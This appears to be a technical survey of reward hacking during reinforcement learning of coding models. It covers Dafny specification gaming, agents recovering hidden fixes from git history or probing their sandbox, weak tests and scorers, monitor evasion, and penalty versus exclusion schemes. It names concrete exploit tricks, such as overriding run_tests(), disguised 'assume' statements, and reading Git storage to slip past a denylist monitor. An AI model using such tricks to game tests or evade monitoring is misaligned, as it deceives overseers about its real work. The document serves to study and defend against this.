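Dafny's verifier negates each goal and sends the negation to Z3, an automatic solver (Dafny, 2023). For the second goal, Z3 searches for a count that is at least 0 before a pass and negative after it. No such count exists, so the goal holds for every list.

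Dafny also verifies this version:

```dafny
method CountZeros(a: seq<int>) returns (count: int)
  ensures count >= 0
{
  count := 0;
}
```

The postcondition requires only that the count not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. That program would fail verification under a stronger postcondition, `ensures count == multiset(a)[0]`, which requires the count to equal the number of times 0 occurs in the list.

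### A policy that returned zero

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (May 2026), Tan reported that a policy had learned to write programs like the second one. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 618 programming problems that came with Dafny contracts, and held back another 265 for validation. The policy wrote eight programs per problem, and training used GRPO with some later refinements.

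A program received a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it built but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. A static check also gave 0 to any program that changed the contract or contained certain constructs that switch off verification. One of these was `assume false`, which makes everything after it provable, as a proof of `False` does in Lean.

The published validation figures are average rewards, which include the partial reward of 0.1, so they only bound the verification rate. If the average is $R$, the share of programs that verified is at most $R$ and at least $(R-0.1)/0.9$. The share equals the lower bound if every other program built and so earned 0.1.

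| Checkpoint | Average training reward | Average validation reward | Possible share of validation programs that verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Not reported | 0.022 | 0–2.2% |
| Step 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 | 53.4–58.1% |
| Step 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 | 48.8–53.9% |

This looks like rapid progress. To find out where it came from, Tan read the programs that the policy had written for five validation problems over the course of training. They had become short and repetitive, and they showed three patterns:

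| Pattern | What the policy did | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial specification | In a problem called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition was `result >= 0`. The policy returned 0. | 1 |
| Leaked solution | In a problem about farm area, the postcondition used a helper function that computed the answer. The policy called the function. | 1 |
| Optimising for the build | The policy settled on code that built but did not verify. | 0.1 |

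Tan calls this specification hacking. Five problems are too few to show how much of the improvement came from it.

The first two patterns need different repairs. Returning 0 for Cowbell Packing gives wrong answers, so the problem needs a better postcondition. The farm program is correct for every input, but the policy learned nothing about solving the problem. Declaring the helper as `ghost` would help, because Dafny allows ghost functions in contracts and proofs but not in code that runs. However, the policy could still copy the formula in the helper's body, $ab-a-b+1$.

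The partial reward can have a large effect even if it is small. As with the copied GPU kernels, if only one program in a group earns any reward, GRPO that divides by the standard deviation gives that program the same advantage whatever the reward's size. On hard problems, where nothing verifies, this strongly pushes the policy towards code that merely builds.

### The verifier was right

Unlike the Lean kernel bugs, this did not involve a verifier error. Dafny correctly proved that 0 is not negative. Dafny's introductory guide says the tool proves that code matches its annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!" The static check also correctly found no tampering, since the policy had not changed the contract.

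Human engineers also write specifications that are too weak. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. Its code discarded duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. When researchers disabled the feature with a small patch, the faulty system still verified.

To fix this, Tan filtered the problems, using Claude Opus 4.5 to score each one for difficulty, how well the contract matched the description, and how much of the solution it leaked. The filter kept 1,149 of the 2,334 problems in a wider collection. It kept only 196 of the 677 in the group that supplied the original training problems, although some of the others were removed only because they were too easy.

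On the filtered problems, the same 7-billion-parameter model reached an average validation reward of 0.247, then fell to 0.097, which is compatible with a verification rate anywhere from 0 to 9.7%. Tan then trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which received Dafny's error messages and had up to four attempts at each problem. The share of problems it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Tan summarises this as an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the first figure is the smaller model's final average reward and the second is the larger model's solve rate. The error messages may have contributed little, since 87 of 90 successful validation attempts in the logs verified on the first try.

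### When the policy writes the contract

In some training tasks, the policy instead receives a finished program and has to write its contract, along with any loop invariants the proof needs. These contracts are useful because Dafny uses only a method's contract, not its code, when it verifies the method's callers. If the contract for `CountZeros` guarantees only that the result is not negative, callers can't prove anything more about it.

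A reward for verification alone is even easier to exploit here, because the policy chooses what Dafny has to prove. The postcondition `ensures true` holds for every program that finishes. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained models on this task and compared two rewards. One paid for contracts that compiled and verified. The other also paid a "subset reward" when Dafny could prove that the new contract was at least as strong as a reference contract, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. This takes two proofs:

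$$\text{Pre}_{\text{ref}}\Rightarrow\text{Pre}_{\text{new}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Pre}_{\text{ref}}\Rightarrow(\text{Post}_{\text{new}}\Rightarrow\text{Post}_{\text{ref}})$$

The new precondition must allow every input that the reference allows, and on those inputs the new postcondition must guarantee at least as much. The table gives results for the smallest and largest models on 512 unseen programs.

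| Training | 0.5B: verified | 0.5B: as strong as reference | 14B: verified | 14B: as strong as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 33.6% | 18.0% | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Verification reward | 92.8% | 20.7% | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Subset reward added | 65.8% | 30.1% | 85.9% | 55.3% |

With the verification reward, the smallest model's verification rate rose by 59 percentage points, but its share of strong contracts rose by less than 3 points. Yan and colleagues found that models left out conditions they could not prove and added trivial ones. The subset reward lowered the verification rate but produced many more useful contracts.

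Strong contracts can be hard to recognise by eye. In one example, a program searches a grid for a princess and returns her row and column. The model trained with the subset reward wrote two postconditions: if both coordinates are −1, the grid contains no princess, and if neither is −1, she is at that position. The paper calls this contract strictly stronger than the reference. As printed, though, it doesn't restrict results with exactly one −1, so a program that always returned (−1, 0) would satisfy it. The reference excludes that result, so the printed contract should not have earned the subset reward.

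### Scoring a contract with wrong answers

The subset reward is limited by the quality of its reference contract. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that searches a list for a name and returns true or false. The reference contract requires only that the name be in the list if the method returns true, so a method that always returns false would satisfy it. A model trained with a reward based on the reference added one condition, that the method must return true if the first item matches. The resulting contract was stronger than the reference and earned full reward, so the model had no incentive to cover the other items.

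SpecRL measures strength with examples of wrong behaviour, called spectests. A language model suggests inputs, the system runs the program to get the correct outputs, and the language model then proposes wrong outputs for the same inputs. A good contract should reject these pairs. For a method that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 for an empty list, the spectests might include these:

| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | Rejected if the contract requires only a non-empty list and a result no smaller than any item |
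|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | No |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | No |
| [ ] | −1 | 99 | No |

The contract fails to reject 14 and 100 because it does not require the result to be in the list. It fails to reject the last pair because its precondition excludes empty lists, and a contract does not constrain the output for excluded inputs.

The reward has four stages. A contract earns 0.05 if the system can extract it from the model's response, another 0.15 if it compiles, and another 0.30 if it verifies. A verified contract also earns 0.50 times the share of spectests it rejects. The contract in the table rejects a quarter of them and earns 0.625 in total.

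Two static rules override these stages. First, a response gets zero if it contains an `assume` statement or changes the program. Second, it gets zero if it contains an empty condition such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. The condition `requires false` makes the proof trivial because it excludes every input. Without the second rule, an empty contract would earn 0.50 for verifying, while a serious attempt that compiled but did not verify would earn 0.20.

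Huang and colleagues tested the stages by removing them one at a time. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 232 difficult programs.

| Training reward | Contracts that verified | Spectests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1.72% | 17.80% |
| All four stages | 4.42% | 22.24% |
| Without spectests | Below 4.42% | 19.11% |
| Without verification | Below 1.72% | 29.42% |

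The model trained without the verification stage rejected the most spectests but wrote the fewest valid contracts. An invalid contract can still reject spectests. For example, the postcondition `ensures false` rejects every output, right or wrong. The spectest scores in the table evidently include contracts that failed to verify, since the verified ones alone could not account for 22%. The scores therefore do not measure how many usable contracts each model wrote.

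No run omits the two static rules, so their effect is unknown. Spectests also treat the program as correct by definition, so if the program contains a bug, a contract that describes the bug exactly gets the highest score.

### Empty conditions in disguise

A ban on the text `ensures true` misses every other way of writing a condition that is always true. The models that Yan and colleagues trained for verification wrote many such conditions, including `-1.111 == -1.111`, `500 <= 5000` and a long condition about every item in a list that ended in `|| true`. Another was `|rpn| >= 0`, which requires that a list's length not be negative.

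Under SpecRL's reward, any of these would escape a literal ban and earn 0.50 as the only postcondition. A contract that rejected half the spectests would earn 0.75, so the reward would still favour stronger contracts. But if no other contract in the group verified for a program, the empty one would get the highest advantage. Granting the 0.30 for verification only when a contract rejects at least one spectest would remove that incentive, however the policy wrote the condition.

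A verifier can also find empty conditions by analysing what they mean. A designer can test a postcondition by asking Dafny to prove that it holds for every possible output, regardless of what the program does. If the proof succeeds, the postcondition excludes no outputs. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes a similar feature in another verification tool, which detects assertions that are always true and rules that hold only because they exclude every case.

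Dafny can warn about disguised forms of `requires false`, such as requiring a number to be both positive and negative. When Z3 proves a goal, it can list the facts it used, and if the goal is not among them, the assumptions probably contradict each other. According to the Dafny project, this check adds about 30% to verification time and can miss cases, because the list may include facts that the proof did not need. A gate based on the warning would let those specifications through.

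None of these checks would reject `count >= 0` for an ordinary integer. The condition excludes negative numbers but still allows almost every wrong answer.

### Proving that a contract is weak

A second program that meets the same contract but behaves differently is convincing evidence that the contract is weak. DafnyCert searches for one by making small changes to the original program, such as swapping two items or adding 1 to a result, and keeping the changed versions that still verify. It then runs the original and a changed version on the same inputs until their outputs differ.

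One DafnyCert example is a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its postcondition is `result >= 0`, and the benchmark had labelled the contract strong. DafnyCert replaced the method's whole body with `result := 0`, and the new version verified. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returned 462 and the replacement returned 0.

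Such labels were often wrong. A language model had been asked to write a strong and a weak contract for each problem in the benchmark. Silva and colleagues proved that, in files with a single method, 252 of the 359 contracts labelled strong were weak. Human annotators did better on a different data set of 218 methods, but still labelled 19 weak contracts as strong.

Replacing the program with default outputs, such as 0 or an empty list, exposed the ladder contract. It also exposed 68.7% of 431 weak contracts, more than any other change. This suggests screening problems like Tan's before training by submitting the default answer to each one and discarding the problem if that answer verifies. The screen takes little compute and doesn't need a reference solution. It would also discard problems whose correct answer is a constant, but those are of little use for training.

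DafnyCert can also prove that a contract is strong, meaning that it allows exactly one output for each permitted input. It generates a short program that calls the method twice with the same input, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the results are equal. Dafny checks these calls using only the method's contract, not its code, so the proof can succeed only if the contract determines the output.

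These proofs can come from an untrusted source. When DafnyCert could not settle a contract automatically, a Claude agent usually supplied the missing evidence, and a separate validator checked it. The validator rebuilds the file from the original and requires every character outside the marked regions to match. Inside those regions, it rejects `assume` and any lemma or method that Dafny would accept without proof. A training system could use the same rules to guard against tampering. They are stricter than a ban on `assume false`, which a policy could evade by writing `assume 1 == 2`.

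Researchers have several other measures of how complete a specification is, meaning how much wrong behaviour it excludes:

| Measure | A specification does well if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference | Dafny proves it at least as strong | The reference may be weak |
| Spectests | It rejects most of the wrong outputs | A finite set can miss some kinds of error |
| Mutation score | Most changed programs fail to verify | Some changes do not affect behaviour |
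| Proof coverage | The proof uses every line of the program | The contract may still allow other outputs |
| Uniqueness proof | It allows one output per input | Some problems have several right answers |

Both proof coverage and the mutation score misjudge specifications in practice. Silva and colleagues tested ProofPulse, a tool based on proof coverage, and found that 393 of the 805 specifications it classified as strong were weak. The mutation score can instead make strong specifications look weak. Of 72 strong contracts that DafnyCert could not certify automatically, 61 had at least one changed program that still verified because the change did not affect the output.

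Uniqueness is a poor requirement for some tasks. If a method may return any position at which a number occurs in a list, the correct contract allows several outputs, and a gate that required a single output would reject it. A wrong contract can also pass the uniqueness test. For example, `ensures count == 0` allows only one output, and the constant version of `CountZeros` verifies against it. Only a comparison with the original task, by a person or with examples with known answers, would show that the contract is wrong.

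## Coding agents in repositories: exploits outside the submitted program

An agent that fixes bugs in a large software project works in a shell, where it can read files, edit them and run commands over many turns. It submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the project's files. Training tasks of this kind usually come from open-source projects on GitHub. The task's designer picks a bug that the maintainers have already fixed, restores the code to its state before the fix and gives the agent the bug report. The scorer applies the agent's patch and runs tests that fail on the old code and pass with the maintainers' fix.

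If an agent finds the maintainers' fix and copies it, the patch is correct, has the right types and would satisfy even a perfect Dafny contract. An honest agent could have written the same lines, so checking the patch alone can't distinguish the two agents, whether the check parses the code, runs it or proves theorems about it. Only the commands each agent ran can reveal the difference. Copying matters for training because the reward reinforces looking for existing fixes, which won't help with a bug nobody has fixed.

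### How a fix survives in the repository

Git, the version-control system these projects use, saves each state of a project as a commit. Branches and tags are names that point to commits. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that resetting a project to an old commit only moves a pointer, so the later commits, including the fix, stay on the disk.

The command `git log --all` lists every commit reachable from a branch, tag or other reference. If the designer deletes those references, `git fsck --lost-found` can still find the commits, because Git normally keeps them for a grace period. To remove the fix, a designer has to delete the references, clear Git's log of where they used to point, and run `git gc --prune=now` to erase the commits. Deleting the entire history would be simpler, but it would take away a legitimate tool, since engineers often read old commits to learn why a piece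 of code exists.

### Leaks and deliberate searches

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) distinguishes leaks in the environment from shortcuts that the agent looks for. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, removed later commits from its training tasks and disabled network access where a task didn't need it. It then used an automated review to search the rollouts of one model, Qwen-Turbo, for suspicious behaviour.

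| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Share of those that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |
| *Leaks in the environment* | | |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the scoring software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the scorer | 8.8% | 56.4% |
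| *Shortcuts the agent sought* | | |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |

Rollouts that exploited leaks passed less often than average, which the Qwen team takes as a sign that closing the leaks reduced their value. Another possible explanation is that agents exploit leaks mostly on hard tasks, where they would otherwise pass even less often. Comparing attempts at the same task would show which explanation is right. It would also match how the policy learns, since GRPO compares attempts within a group.

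Even a behaviour with a below-average pass rate can receive a lot of reward. Based on the table, about 20% of passing rollouts included a search of the repository's history, and about 5% included retrieving a copy of the solution.

### A monitor for the agent's log

The Qwen team therefore added a monitor that inspects the whole rollout: its commands, network requests, opened and edited files, and final patch. It compares these with a list of risky patterns, such as searching GitHub for the original fix or querying a particular commit's identifier. A match lowers the rollout's reward. After each stretch of training, a language model agent reads a sample of recent rollouts, and the team adds any new shortcut that recurs to the list.

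The next table shows how Qwen-Turbo performed on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, after training with and without the monitor. A pass is clean if the monitor found nothing suspicious in the rollout.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, monitor | Flagged passes, no monitor | Flagged passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% | 65.0% | 41.4% | 0.7% |
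| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% | 66.3% | 23.8% | 0.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% | 50.3% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| Average | 40.2% | 60.5% | 28.6% | 0.6% |

An ordinary test suite would count both clean and flagged passes. By that count, the model trained without the monitor passed 68.8% of the time on average, and the model trained with it passed 61.1%. Anyone who looked only at test results would have chosen the model that cheated more. In the run without the monitor, clean passes fell sharply late in training while the total pass rate stayed high.

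The 20-point rise in clean passes probably overstates the gain in ability. The model trained without the monitor may have been able to solve many of the tasks on which it took a shortcut, but those passes did not count as clean. The same monitor was also used both to penalise shortcuts and to measure clean passes, so if a policy learned to evade it, the undetected shortcuts would count as clean. An independent review of unflagged rollouts would be a better test.

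Agents can evade the monitor because it relies on a denylist, which it applies to a log instead of a program. A rule that matches `git show` would miss a short Python script that opens Git's storage files and decompresses them. The log of opened files would reveal the script, but ordinary Git commands open the same files, so a rule against reading them would penalise honest work. Updating the list helps only after a new trick is common enough for the reviewing agent to notice.

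### Attempts in a sealed environment

Closing the leaks does not stop agents from looking for them. Gui gave eight models from Chinese developers 20 tasks from three large projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler collection LLVM. A ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, served as a baseline. Each model tried every task three times. The environment had no network access and no later commits, and the agents could read files but not change them. Gui sorted the attempts to find the answer into three levels of severity:

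- **Low:** searching branches for commits newer than the starting point, or trying to fetch the fix from the project's website.
- **High:** reading Git's internal storage to recover commits that no name points to.
- **Critical:** searching the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests, or probing the limits of the sandbox.

Nearly every model made such attempts. The only tasks without any were two simple ones, correcting a malformed email address and adding a file type to a list. In one run on a Linux networking bug, a DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the repository. It searched the original copy's branches, looked for unreachable commits, tried to contact kernel.org and searched for cached source packages. When all of this failed, it went back to planning the fix.

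Some of these counts may include honest work, because Gui's rules classify commands by what they access. Listing `/usr/include` counts as critical, although an engineer might do it to see which libraries are available. Gui makes an exception for one task, a build failure in which inspecting installed packages was a sensible step. That was the only task on which Claude Opus 4.8 triggered a rule.

Gui believes the models learned this behaviour in training environments that leaked answers. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not compare models trained with and without such leaks. The tasks were also chosen to be hard enough to provoke cheating, so the results do not show how often these models search for answers in everyday work. Still, a policy that begins training with this habit is likely to find any leak the designer missed.

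### Tests that accept wrong patches

An agent that never looks for the answer can still earn reward for a wrong patch if the tests are weak. Rajan measured how often this was possible on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. A language model was given the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the official fix. It then tried to write a patch that passed the tests without solving the problem.

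The model sometimes wrote a correct fix, so a patch that passed the tests was not necessarily an exploit. For each task, a second model therefore wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the results with those of the official fix. The table shows the share of tasks whose tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the official fix.

| Attacking model | Differs on any input tried | Differs on an input the bug report describes |
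|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the official fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the safer measure, since two valid fixes can differ on inputs the bug report doesn't cover. The bottom row is closest to training, where the policy has no access to the official fix. On R2E-Gym, a set of repository tasks made for training, Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 2 to 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a usable result.

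The audit's first version, from June 2026, reported 28.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. That version did not compare passing patches with the official fix, and for three of its 14 "hackable" tasks the model had produced only that fix. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 could not see the fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches still matched it. Some of these matches may come from memory, but the official fix for a small bug is often the shortest patch that passes. A gate that rejected every patch identical to the official fix would therefore reject honest work.

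A static rule could catch some of the exploits. One patch for astropy, an astronomy library, inspected the call stack and behaved differently when it found a particular test there. Few legitimate bug fixes need to do that. But another patch, from rollouts that developers had used to train a model, removed security checks from a login service. Its code was ordinary, and only someone who knew what the service should do could tell that the checks were missing.

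That patch came from rollouts released with SWE-smith, a set of repository tasks with artificially inserted bugs. The rollouts were kept because they passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of them alongside the official fixes, and a model that reviewed the differences judged 6.9% to be wrong, compared with 5.4% for R2E-Gym's released rollouts. No person labelled these cases, and other model reviews of the SWE-smith rollouts gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%.

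Language models can write extra tests to block such patches, but those tests need checking. Of 105 generated tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the official fix, so they would have rejected a correct solution. In the run that kept such tests, an LLM judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan's later procedure keeps a test only if the official fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. It produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data.

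Tasks can also remain exploitable after careful human repair. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing tasks for SWE-bench Pro V2, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 still found exploits for 23 of the 100 tasks that Rajan sampled. In Terminal-Bench 4.1, a scorer accepted a Lean proof after a custom tactic had switched off the kernel's type check.

### Scanning the reward code

Designers can also use static checks on the scorer, as *CUA-Gym* does with the reward scripts for its computer-use tasks. Two language model agents prepare each task. The Generator builds a starting state and a correctly finished state on separate virtual machines. The Discriminator writes the reward script without seeing the Generator's code, which keeps the script from merely checking that the Generator's steps took place.

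Before the script runs, a scan searches its text and syntax tree for six patterns:

- setting a flag such as `chart_verified` to `True` without calculating anything
- giving a flag a constant value and then adding it to the score
- returning 0.5 or 1.0 without inspecting the environment
- awarding points because a file exists, without checking its contents
- running an external program through `subprocess`
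- adding points below a comment that claims a check, with no code that performs it

Python's syntax tree leaves out comments, so the last pattern needs a text search. Any match ends the round and sends the script back to the Discriminator. A script that passes the scan must also return exactly 0 for the starting state and 1 for the finished state. If it doesn't, the Generator receives a report and revises its own scripts. The system discards a task that still fails after five rounds.

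These conditions test the script on only two states, so a weak script can satisfy them. One of the tasks in *CUA-Gym* is to highlight the cells in a revenue column that fall below the column's average, using a light-red fill. This script would pass:

```python
def reward(sheet):
    if len(sheet.conditional_formatting) > 0:
        return 1.0
    return 0.0
```

The starting spreadsheet has no automatic highlighting and the finished one does, so the script returns 0 for the first and 1 for the second, as required. The script contains none of the six patterns, because it inspects the spreadsheet. But it would give full reward to an agent that highlighted the wrong column in green.

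Two later filters removed about 4,400 tasks and left 32,112. In one, several language models voted on each task's quality. In the other, a capable agent attempted the task, and the system compared the script's score with a model's judgement of the final screen. The vote might catch the weak highlighting script, but the comparison probably would not, because the script and the model would both give full marks to an agent that highlights the right cells. *CUA-Gym* acknowledges that loose checks can survive and that its rewards ignore how the agent reached the final state.

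### Attacking the scorer to repair it

Finding a loose check requires an agent that tries to exploit it. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to cheat on 1,968 tasks for agents that work in a terminal. The models succeeded on 323 (16%) without seeing the scorer's code. One task was to configure a virtual display with three screen resolutions. An agent instead replaced the program that lists the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text.

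Zhong and colleagues then automated the repairs with three language model agents:

1. A hacker tries to earn full reward without doing the task. It can read the scorer's code.
2. A fixer changes the scorer to block the exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the system undoes the change.

The cycle repeats until the hacker finds nothing more or the budget runs out. Fixers share repairs that apply to several tasks.

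Access to the scorer's code helped the hacker find exploits that other attackers missed. On a KernelBench task, the score was the reference program's running time divided by the submission's. The hacker searched Python's memory for the reference program and made it do pointless work, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts by a stronger model without access to the code used this trick.

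The solver was essential. To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced it with a fixed reference solution. That solution never called `load_inline`, PyTorch's standard function for compiling CUDA code, so it did not reveal that the fixers' changes had broken the function. The final scorer blocked every attack but also rejected every honest submission. After Zhong and colleagues had a model relax the two defences responsible, the scorer accepted 98% of honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro and still blocked the attacks.

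### Restricting what the agent can reach

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested general precautions rather than fixes for individual exploits. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as analysing server logs or training a small classifier, without encouraging them to cheat. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. It found a file of precomputed answers in a neighbouring folder and copied them. When that folder was removed, o3 did the task honestly.

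Four precautions each lowered the average exploit rate from 6.5%. Randomising file names or tokens passed between steps reduced it to 5.2%, verifying each step to 4.4%, and removing unnecessary files to 4.1%. The most effective precaution was to run the scorer outside the agent's sandbox, protect its files and reject badly formed answers, which reduced the rate to 3.8%. All four together reduced it to 0.8%. If their effects were independent, the combined rate would be about 1.3%, so they seem to block largely different exploits.

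The table compares these results with those of Zhong and colleagues, who used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the attacker. For KernelBench and Terminal Bench, the success rates come from separate attempts to solve the tasks honestly.

| Environment | Instructions to the agent | Exploit rate before | Exploit rate after | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step tool tasks | Do the task | 6.5% | 0.8% | 83.2% | 82.8% |
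| KernelBench | Cheat | 76% | 0% | 98% | 98% |
| KernelBench | Use a known exploit | 62% | 0% | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench | Cheat | 39% | 17% | 76% | 65% |
| Terminal Bench | Use a known exploit | 50% | 39% | 76% | 65% |

KernelBench's tasks share one scorer, so a single set of repairs protects them all. Terminal Bench's 77 tasks each have their own tests and need more specific repairs, some of which were too strict. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a test that also rejected legitimate changes to the model's objective. Another task required securely erasing files by overwriting them. This leaves the same visible files as ordinary deletion, so the scorer could not distinguish the two, and no change to the tests could fix that.

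The zeros for KernelBench do not rule out all reward hacking, because Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12. A submission that left the work to PyTorch and reported no speedup would count as a failed attack, even though the reward in *Kevin* was higher for such a submission than for a slow but legitimate kernel.

Thaman's rates depend on rules that search each run's log for exploits. In a manual audit, 47 of 50 flagged runs contained real exploits, and none of 50 unflagged runs did. At 95% confidence, up to 5.8% of unflagged runs could contain an exploit, much more than the 0.8% that the rules found after hardening.

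The models in these comparisons were already trained, so the results do not show how a policy would adapt if trained against the hardened scorers. Thaman found that exploits became more common when the tasks were harder to solve honestly. In versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts but larger data sets and tighter limits, a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the increase for Claude, taken by itself, could be due to chance.

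## What training does with a rejected program: penalties, exclusion and other defences

Once a gate rejects a program, the training system can give the program a reward of zero, give it a large negative reward, or leave it out of the update. These options affect training differently even when the gate is always right.

### One group worked by hand

Suppose a policy writes eight probabilistic programs for one prompt. Seven are legitimate and score −2 nats each, and one is an exploit that scores +20. Mean-centred GRPO subtracts the group average from each score, so every program's advantage depends on the score that the exploit contributes to that average.

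| Treatment of the exploit | Group average | Exploit's advantage | Each honest program's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.75 | +19.25 | −2.75 |
| Reward of 0 | −1.75 | +1.75 | −0.25 |
| Reward of −100 | −14.25 | −85.75 | +12.25 |
| Exclusion | −2 | None | 0 |

When the data are coin flips, giving a rejected program a reward of zero still makes the exploit more likely and honest programs less likely, because zero is the highest score an honest program can get. Zero is safe when the scorer is a test suite that returns 0 or 1, because no honest program can then score less than a rejected one.

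More generally, if a gate gives one program in a group of $G$ the value $c$, and the other programs average $h$, the rejected program's advantage is

$$A=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(c-h).$$

Its sign depends only on whether $c$ is below $h$. A value of −3 would therefore have been enough here, giving the exploit −0.875 and each honest program +0.125.

A designer might still choose −100, since honest programs can score far below −2 on a hard prompt. But such a large penalty lowers the group average so much that even poor honest programs get a positive advantage. Suppose one of the seven honest programs is a poor model that scores −12. With the exploit at −100, the group average is −15.5, so the poor model gets an advantage of +3.5 and becomes more likely. If the exploit is excluded, the poor model's advantage is −8.57, because training compares it only with the other honest programs.

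If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the exploit in the original group gets an advantage of −2.65 and each honest program gets +0.38, whether the rejection value is −3 or −100. A large penalty still does harm when the honest programs earn different rewards, because it inflates the standard deviation and so shrinks the differences between their advantages.

Exclusion, however, never makes the exploit less likely. The policy also learns nothing from the original group, because the seven remaining programs have the same score.

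The choice between a penalty and exclusion also matters when the gate rejects an honest program by mistake. With a penalty, the program would get the same −85.75 as the exploit, which would push the policy away from everything in it. Exclusion would only lose the program as training data. The more often a gate rejects honest programs, the stronger the case for excluding rejected programs instead of penalising them. If the range of honest scores is unknown, a designer could also set the rejection value slightly below the lowest honest score in each group.

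### A benchmark in which the policy can replace its tests

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) compared penalties and exclusion by training Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. If the submitted program defines its own `run_tests()`, it replaces the scorer's version, so the model can write one that always passes.

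A correct program earned a reward of 3.0, and correctly formatted code earned another 0.5. Before training, the model used or attempted the exploit in 0.09% of responses, or about once every four steps at 256 programs per step. That was enough for every undefended run to learn the exploit within about 100 steps, and the trained models used it on 79% of test problems.

The defences combined a monitor, which flags suspected exploits, with one of two responses. A penalty subtracted 3.0 from a flagged program's reward. Screening excluded the program from the update. The monitors were these:

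- **Ground truth.** This monitor runs the real tests and so identifies every successful use of the exploit. Some runs added random errors to reduce its accuracy to 90% or 70%.
- **A probe.** This is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations.
- **An LLM judge.** Claude Haiku 4.5 read each program and answered yes or no.

With the ground-truth monitor, penalties and screening both nearly eliminated hacking, and the models solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. With imperfect monitors, penalties suppressed hacking more reliably. Hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run, out of equal numbers of each, though five cases are too few to rule out chance. At the same monitor accuracy, however, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties.

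Even with perfect screening, hacking rose to 0.9%. The ground-truth monitor flagged a program only if it failed the real tests, so a correct program that also replaced `run_tests()` kept its reward, and such replacements became more common. The benchmark had no syntax-tree rule against defining a function with that name. Such a rule would have caught those programs too, without rejecting legitimate solutions, which never need the name. An engineer could also remove the loophole by loading the real tests after the submission, so that the scorer's definition replaces the policy's.

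### How large a penalty has to be

In one penalty run, the policy learned to hack although the monitor was 90% accurate. A flagged exploit kept its 0.5 reward for formatting, and one that the monitor missed earned the full 3.5. An exploit therefore earned an average of $0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8$, more than the 0.5 earned by an incorrect program without an exploit.

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let $s$ be the share of honest attempts that solve the problem, $r$ the share of exploits that the monitor flags, $f$ the share of honest programs that it flags by mistake, and $P$ the penalty. An exploit earns $3.5-rP$ on average and an honest attempt earns $0.5+3s-fP$. Honesty pays better when

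$$P>\frac{3(1-s)}{r-f}.$$

With $r=0.9$, $f=0.1$ and a solve rate of 35%, the penalty has to exceed 2.44, so 3.0 is enough. On a problem that the policy never solves, it has to exceed 3.75. A penalty of 3.0 can therefore discourage hacking on a typical problem but be too small to discourage it on the hardest ones. *Steering RL Training* suggests raising the penalty to 4.0, which would exceed both thresholds, but each false rejection would then be penalised more heavily.

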